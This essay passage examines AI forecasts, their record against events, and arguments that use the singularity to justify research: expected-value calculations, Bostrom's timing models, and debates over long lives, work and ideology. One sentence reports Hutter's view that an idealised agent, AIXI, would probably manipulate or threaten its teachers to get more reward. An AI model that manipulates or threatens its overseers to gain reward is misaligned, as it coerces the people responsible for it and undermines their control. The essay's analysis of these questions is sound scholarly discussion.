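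The median forecast of the researchers in the 2023 survey was that AI was 22 years away from proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. They expected it to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar reward. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey published in late 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or help substantially, by 2040. A proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, in November 2026.

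Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis to explain why dates for AI are unreliable. People can predict "grind", such as the steady improvement of computer chips, because many small efforts average out, but they cannot predict insight. Armstrong and Sotala doubted that anyone could say when the hypothesis would be settled. They were right that it was unpredictable, which is why the forecasts in this case were far too late. Uncertainty about a date means that AI could arrive earlier or later than forecast, though their argument is often taken as a reason to expect it later than its supporters claim.

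### What AI can do and what the world does with it

Since 2020 forecasters have tended to underestimate what AI would be able to do, but forecasts have more often overstated how much technology would change people's lives. The science-fiction writers scored 51% on what technology would be able to do and 35% on its effects. Keynes was right about income, but the fifteen-hour week he predicted did not arrive. The 1960 population equation failed when parents chose smaller families.

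In 1998 Dixon predicted, roughly correctly, that phone lines would become much cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. People bought mobile phones instead. Even a forecaster who knows exactly how cheap or capable a technology will become must still guess what people will want, what rivals will offer and what governments will allow.

Even forecasts of the near future can be hard to check. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts that came due that year, concludes that he was probably wrong, but the true figure might have been quite high. Nobody had a count of all the code that programmers were writing. The prediction also combined a claim about AI's ability with one about how many companies would use it.

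There are exceptions on both sides. For two decades the International Energy Agency repeatedly underestimated how fast the world would adopt solar panels. De Grey's 2004 forecast about mice concerned an ability, but it did not come true. How quickly someone can check the result may be a more accurate dividing line. A computer can check a proof in minutes, so an AI can try again thousands of times a day, but a researcher who wants to know whether a mouse lives longer has to wait for it to die. Manufacturers make solar panels by the million and learn something from each generation that they can use in the next.

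On this view, knowing when AI will reach a given level helps less than one might expect in predicting when ageing or paid work will end. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 had known that AI would settle a third of the most-discussed open problems in mathematics during one half of 2026. They would probably not have guessed that American unemployment would be 4% at the end of that year.

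## Using the forecasts to justify research

Many forecasters of the singularity also argue that people should help to bring it about. They say that if AI could end ageing and poverty, research that leads to such AI must be among the most valuable work anyone can do. That conclusion requires evidence that the research would change what happens and a reason to think the result would be good, and a forecast cannot provide either.

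### The reasons researchers and companies have given

Good's 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The writer James Barrat points out on Gizmodo that people who quote the paper usually leave this claim out. Good followed it with a research programme, writing that people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both to design the machine. Much of the paper develops his own theory of how groups of neurons work together. He later changed his mind. In a 1998 note about his life, which Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because competition between countries would stop anyone from preventing a takeover by machines.

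In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) used the promise of medical progress to justify building machines that could take over the hardest problems in science. With their help, he expected medicine to make "giant strides every month". He guessed that the first such machine would cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, and called that "cheap at the price". He also expected the elimination of disease to cause overpopulation and robots to cause unemployment, and hoped the machines would suggest remedies.

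Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, argued most directly for research on theory. He called a general theory of problem solving "the most critical bottleneck" on the way to human-level machines, and thought developing one would probably take 2 to 25 years. He complained that too few people were working on it because the commercial success of expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's knowledge) was drawing bright graduate students away. He hoped that intelligent machines would help with projects as large as feeding and housing billions of people. He was also arguing for his own field, and listed his own work among the promising approaches.

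Later events did not support these research plans. Engineers built today's most capable systems by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, without first working out how the brain thinks or agreeing on a general theory of intelligence. Good was right to expect artificial neural networks, and Solomonoff was right that machines would have to learn English rather than follow hand-written rules, but engineers did not need the theories the two men were working on to achieve either.

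Hutter, whose work builds on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, uses the singularity to justify theory in a different way. He and Shane Legg defined an agent's intelligence as its average success at reaching goals across every environment a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter calls AIXI, would need unlimited computation, so nobody can build it. But he expects competing superintelligences to get ever closer to it, so mathematicians could learn about them now by studying AIXI. He thinks, for instance, that AIXI would probably manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. This gives even someone who dreads the singularity a reason to do the research. Hutter says he has not considered whether the futures he describes are desirable.

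Company leaders more often appeal to the benefits. Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* because he thought most people were "underestimating just how radical the upside of AI could be". He also has a personal reason. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that his father had died of an illness that became far more curable a few years later. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the television programme *60 Minutes* the same year that an end to disease was within reach, perhaps within a decade.

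Some leaders treat AI as a substitute for other work on a problem. In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), an interview about his book *More Everything Forever*, Becker says Altman proposed addressing climate change by building a superintelligence and asking it for help. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, reportedly argued that the world will miss its climate goals anyway and should use more energy to reach AGI sooner. Becker replies that most of the necessary technology already exists and that the obstacle is political persuasion. He separates technology from persuasion too sharply, since cheap solar panels have made climate policy easier to win support for, but he is right that waiting for AGI gives up emissions reductions that are available now.

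### Chance times stakes

These arguments have a common structure, which is to multiply the chance of success by the value of success. Suppose a donor is considering a $100 million programme of research on general intelligence. Ageing causes roughly 40 million deaths a year. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that advanced AI would end those deaths, and that, if it would, the programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing that day forward by a year. The expected number of lives saved is

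40 million × 0.1 × 0.001 = 4,000

or one for every $25,000. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best existing charities save a life for around $5,000, so on these figures the donor should buy malaria nets. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | $25,000 |
| AI is certain to end ageing | 40,000 | $2,500 |
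| The chance that AI ends ageing is 1% | 400 | $250,000 |
| The programme's chance of making a difference is 1 in 100,000 | 40 | $2.5 million |
| The programme also adds a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills everyone | −4,300 | None |

The choice between funding the research and funding malaria nets depends first on the chance that AI would end ageing. The research is the better choice if that chance is above 50%, but nobody has a good enough record of long-range forecasting to tell 50% from 10%. A donor would therefore be basing the choice on a guess.

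The programme's chance of making a difference matters even more, but the forecasts don't cover it. Raising the chance that AI ends ageing from 10% to 100% increases the expected benefit only tenfold, while a researcher's influence could easily be a thousand times smaller than the donor hopes. That influence was probably larger in 1985, when few people worked on general intelligence, than it is now that big companies employ thousands.

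A very confident forecast can weaken the case for research. Becker criticises Kurzweil for writing about technology as if its progress were inevitable, when Moore's law lasted because chip industry executives decided to keep paying for it. If the Singularity were going to arrive in 2045 whatever anyone did, no research programme could bring it forward. Anyone who uses the forecast to justify research therefore has to admit that the outcome depends on people's choices.

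The last row of the table shows that a very small risk can reverse the result. With 8.3 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,300 expected deaths, about twice the number of lives the programme saves. The same reasoning can also justify working on safety. In 2012, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI this century and that an intelligence explosion could be disastrous or enormously beneficial. They concluded that people should work to improve the odds of a controlled explosion.

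### Speed against safety

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom made the stakes far larger by counting people who do not yet exist. He argued that advanced technology could support vast numbers of happy people on planets around other stars, so delaying it means fewer people get to live. He conservatively estimated the loss at a hundred trillion potential lives per second of delay.

Bostrom concluded that anyone moved by the size of the future should care much more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a decade loses a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the opportunity lasts a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, people now usually use the phrase for the cost of failing to expand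 into space, not the cost of delay.

The conclusion changes if only people alive today count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive is going to die. In the simplest version, a person has 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill everyone. The second figure is the average for someone whose risk of death stays at that of a healthy young adult. Building it then raises life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

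That threshold depends on the forecast about ageing. The table repeats the calculation for smaller gains.

| Remaining years with superintelligence | Highest risk of death that still raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% |
| 110 (a 40-year-old lives to 150) | 64% |
| 50 | 20% |

A person who doubts the forecasts of very long lives should therefore accept much less risk. Using life expectancy as the measure also gives a year at 900 the same value as a year at 45. Bostrom's later models correct for this and several other factors, and still often favour moving quickly to the ability to build superintelligence, then pausing briefly before using it fully. When he introduced the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warned that it leaves out other important considerations, including the view he took in 2003.

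The comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A patient chooses the operation and bears the risk, but a company that builds superintelligence imposes the risk on billions of people who have not agreed to it. A 20-year-old also has more to lose, and less reason to hurry, than a 75-year-old. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, finds the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In *Full speed ahead*, he attacks both Bostrom's paper and a recent one by Amodei.

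People who value their own survival above everyone else's have a stronger reason to gamble on AGI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could easily look rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish decision-makers should accept a higher one. Better safety techniques might fail to make the world safer, because a selfish company could use them to launch earlier at the same level of risk.

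### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Multiplying chances by stakes gives strange results when the stakes are astronomical. By Bostrom's estimate, research with a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing space settlement forward by one second would be worth 100,000 lives. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an absurdly large reward. However little Pascal believes the man, a big enough promise makes handing over the wallet the better bet. If such calculations can decide what people do, anybody can win an argument by inventing a larger number. Truly endless life would make the problem worse, because every project with any chance of achieving it would have the same infinite expected value.

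One answer is to ignore chances below some threshold. But a programme with a 1% chance of success could meet the threshold even if each of its 10,000 contributors, judged separately, did not.

The more common answer is that the chances are not tiny. That is a good reply to anyone who doubts that AI will transform the world at all, and events since 2020 have strengthened it. But it concerns only the chance of that transformation, and the donor also needs to know the chance that the research affects it. Voting shows the difference. One vote almost never decides an election, yet voting can still be worthwhile, because the election certainly takes place, many people have a stake in it and votes certainly count towards the result. A theory of intelligence resembles a vote only if there is good evidence that such theories contribute to the outcome.

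### Whether a very long life would be good

The calculations so far have assumed that living for centuries would benefit people. The British philosopher Bernard Williams denied this in *The Makropulos Case* (1973). He discussed a play by Karel Čapek about a woman who takes an elixir and stays 42 for 300 years, until everything bores her and she refuses another dose. Williams thought that people go on living for the sake of particular projects and attachments. He argued that if a person's character stays the same, they will eventually exhaust everything that could matter to them. If it keeps changing, they have little reason to hope for a distant future that somebody very different will enjoy.

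The American philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that only some pleasures wear out. Climbing a mountain to prove one can may be satisfying only once, but people return to music, good food, sex and prayer throughout their lives, provided they leave some time in between. People's characters also change a great deal in an ordinary life, yet few people think this gives a 20-year-old no reason to want to reach 80.

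Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, similarly distinguish the fun of learning something new from the fun of working something out in a new way. About 2,000 years after Euclid proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers, for example, Euler found a new proof. They argue that there is no limit to what a mind could learn, but admit that they cannot prove there is no limit to what it would enjoy. The first does not imply the second, since there are also infinitely many long multiplications, which most people would soon tire of doing.

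*Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025), a review of Kurzweil's latest book, argues that things matter to people because they can lose them, so a being that could not die would no longer find anything important. This objection applies to a life without danger, which the medical forecasts do not promise. People who stopped ageing could still lose friends and opportunities, and could still die in accidents. The objection is stronger against uploading. Hutter expects life to become less valuable once anyone can restore yesterday's back-up, and thinks people might then take part in deadly activities for fun.

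Williams's argument is also weaker against the forecasts than against true immortality, because people who lived for centuries could presumably choose to die. But if most of them did so after 200 years, a calculation that assumes 1,400 would greatly overstate the gain.

Good's worry about overpopulation is easier to quantify. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued and nobody died, the world's population would grow by 13 billion in a century, to more than 21 billion. Birth rates would probably keep falling, which would slow the growth but leave a society with very few children.

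### Whether a life without work would be good

On the page after Good's 1962 essay, the AI pioneer Oliver Selfridge wrote that being unemployed is "a harder job than most" and deserves higher pay. If the unemployed were paid enough, he joked, they would give up half of that pay to have a job.

Research on unemployment supports his view. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books as before. The economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1980s were 50 to 100% more likely to die in the following year than similar men who kept theirs. Twenty years later, their yearly risk of death was still 10 to 15% higher.

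These people lost money and status along with their work, so the studies cannot show what would happen in a rich society where nobody had a job. Two other findings are more relevant. German researchers found in 2014 that long-term unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although little else about their lives had changed. Part of the damage seems to come from being out of work when others expect you to have a job, and that part would disappear if nobody worked. Swedes who won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives more than a decade later, though most of those with jobs kept working.

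Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) discusses what would be left for people to do if machines could do everything better. He distinguishes losing paid work from a deeper kind of redundancy, in which leisure loses its point too. For example, people who exercise to stay fit would have no need to if a pill worked better, and parents might find a machine more skilled than they are at comforting their child.

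Bostrom answers that people could still enjoy themselves and could adopt goals for the sake of the effort, as golfers do when they use clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole. Some purposes would also remain real, because only a particular person can keep a promise or honour a parent. This is a reasonable answer for people who like games and have close families. It offers less to people who want their work to be needed by strangers, as nurses and builders often say they do. A forecast that treats the end of work purely as a benefit omits this loss.

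### Religion, ideology and profit

Critics also argue that the forecasters believe in these futures for reasons unrelated to evidence. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil with early Jewish and Christian prophets of the apocalypse. He argued that both groups feel out of place in a world of weakness and death, expect a new world soon, and believe they will enter it in better bodies. He added that the promise of salvation attracts money and prestige to research on robots and AI.

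Sarosiek calls Kurzweil's vision a "secular eschatology", a doctrine of the end of the world without a god. Kurzweil says in one heading that "diligent people" will reach longevity escape velocity by around 2030, a promise that resembles salvation for the faithful. Some religious writers object to this imitation of religion. In *Technological Salvation?*, tedp warns that such hopes tempt people to idolatry.

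In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace seven overlapping movements to eugenics, the twentieth-century effort to improve humanity by controlling who had children. The movements, whose initials form the acronym, are transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements inherited the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence. Good's 1962 essay offers some support. He wrote that if machines' abilities turned out to have a limit, the main hope for an explosion of progress would be "specially bred men and women".

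Gebru and Torres also object to AGI as an engineering project. Engineers can test a medical scanner because they know what it is for, but nobody can list the conditions in which a system meant to do everything should work. They recommend building AI for defined tasks instead. This argument does not depend on the seven movements having anything in common.

Becker's book, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, describes "the ideology of technological salvation". He argues that this belief lets executives think that what makes them rich also saves the world, and that it excuses them from moral responsibility because nobody is to blame for an inevitable future. He also sees a personal motive in Kurzweil, whose father died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his father's belongings and hopes to use them to recreate him.

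In the Singularity Weblog interview *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech’s Future Myths*, Becker calls visions of AI overlords and Mars colonies "distractions from the present". The best test of that idea so far looked at warnings about AI, not promises. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich reported in 2025 that, in experiments with more than 10,000 people, reading about AI as a threat to humanity did not reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured opinions, so a focus on the distant future could still draw money and politicians' time away from present problems.

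#### What a motive can show

The usual reply is that the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like the biblical creation, but later evidence supported it. Kurzweil's grief and Amodei's loss have no bearing on whether a treatment works, and wanting to cure the disease that killed one's father is a good reason to study medicine. Becker accepts this in practice. He writes that nobody can just laugh off Kurzweil's ideas, and spends most of his chapter on transistors, brains and nanotechnology.

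Motives do matter when the evidence is someone's judgement. A reader can check the price of a computer chip without trusting Kurzweil, but can't look up the chance that a research programme will make a difference or cause a disaster. The people who supply those estimates are usually the ones asking for the money. Solomonoff judged the importance of his own field, and an AI company judges how much good its next model will do and how dangerous it will be. These estimates affect the answer most in the example of the $100 million programme, so a donor should get them from someone who has nothing to gain from the grant.
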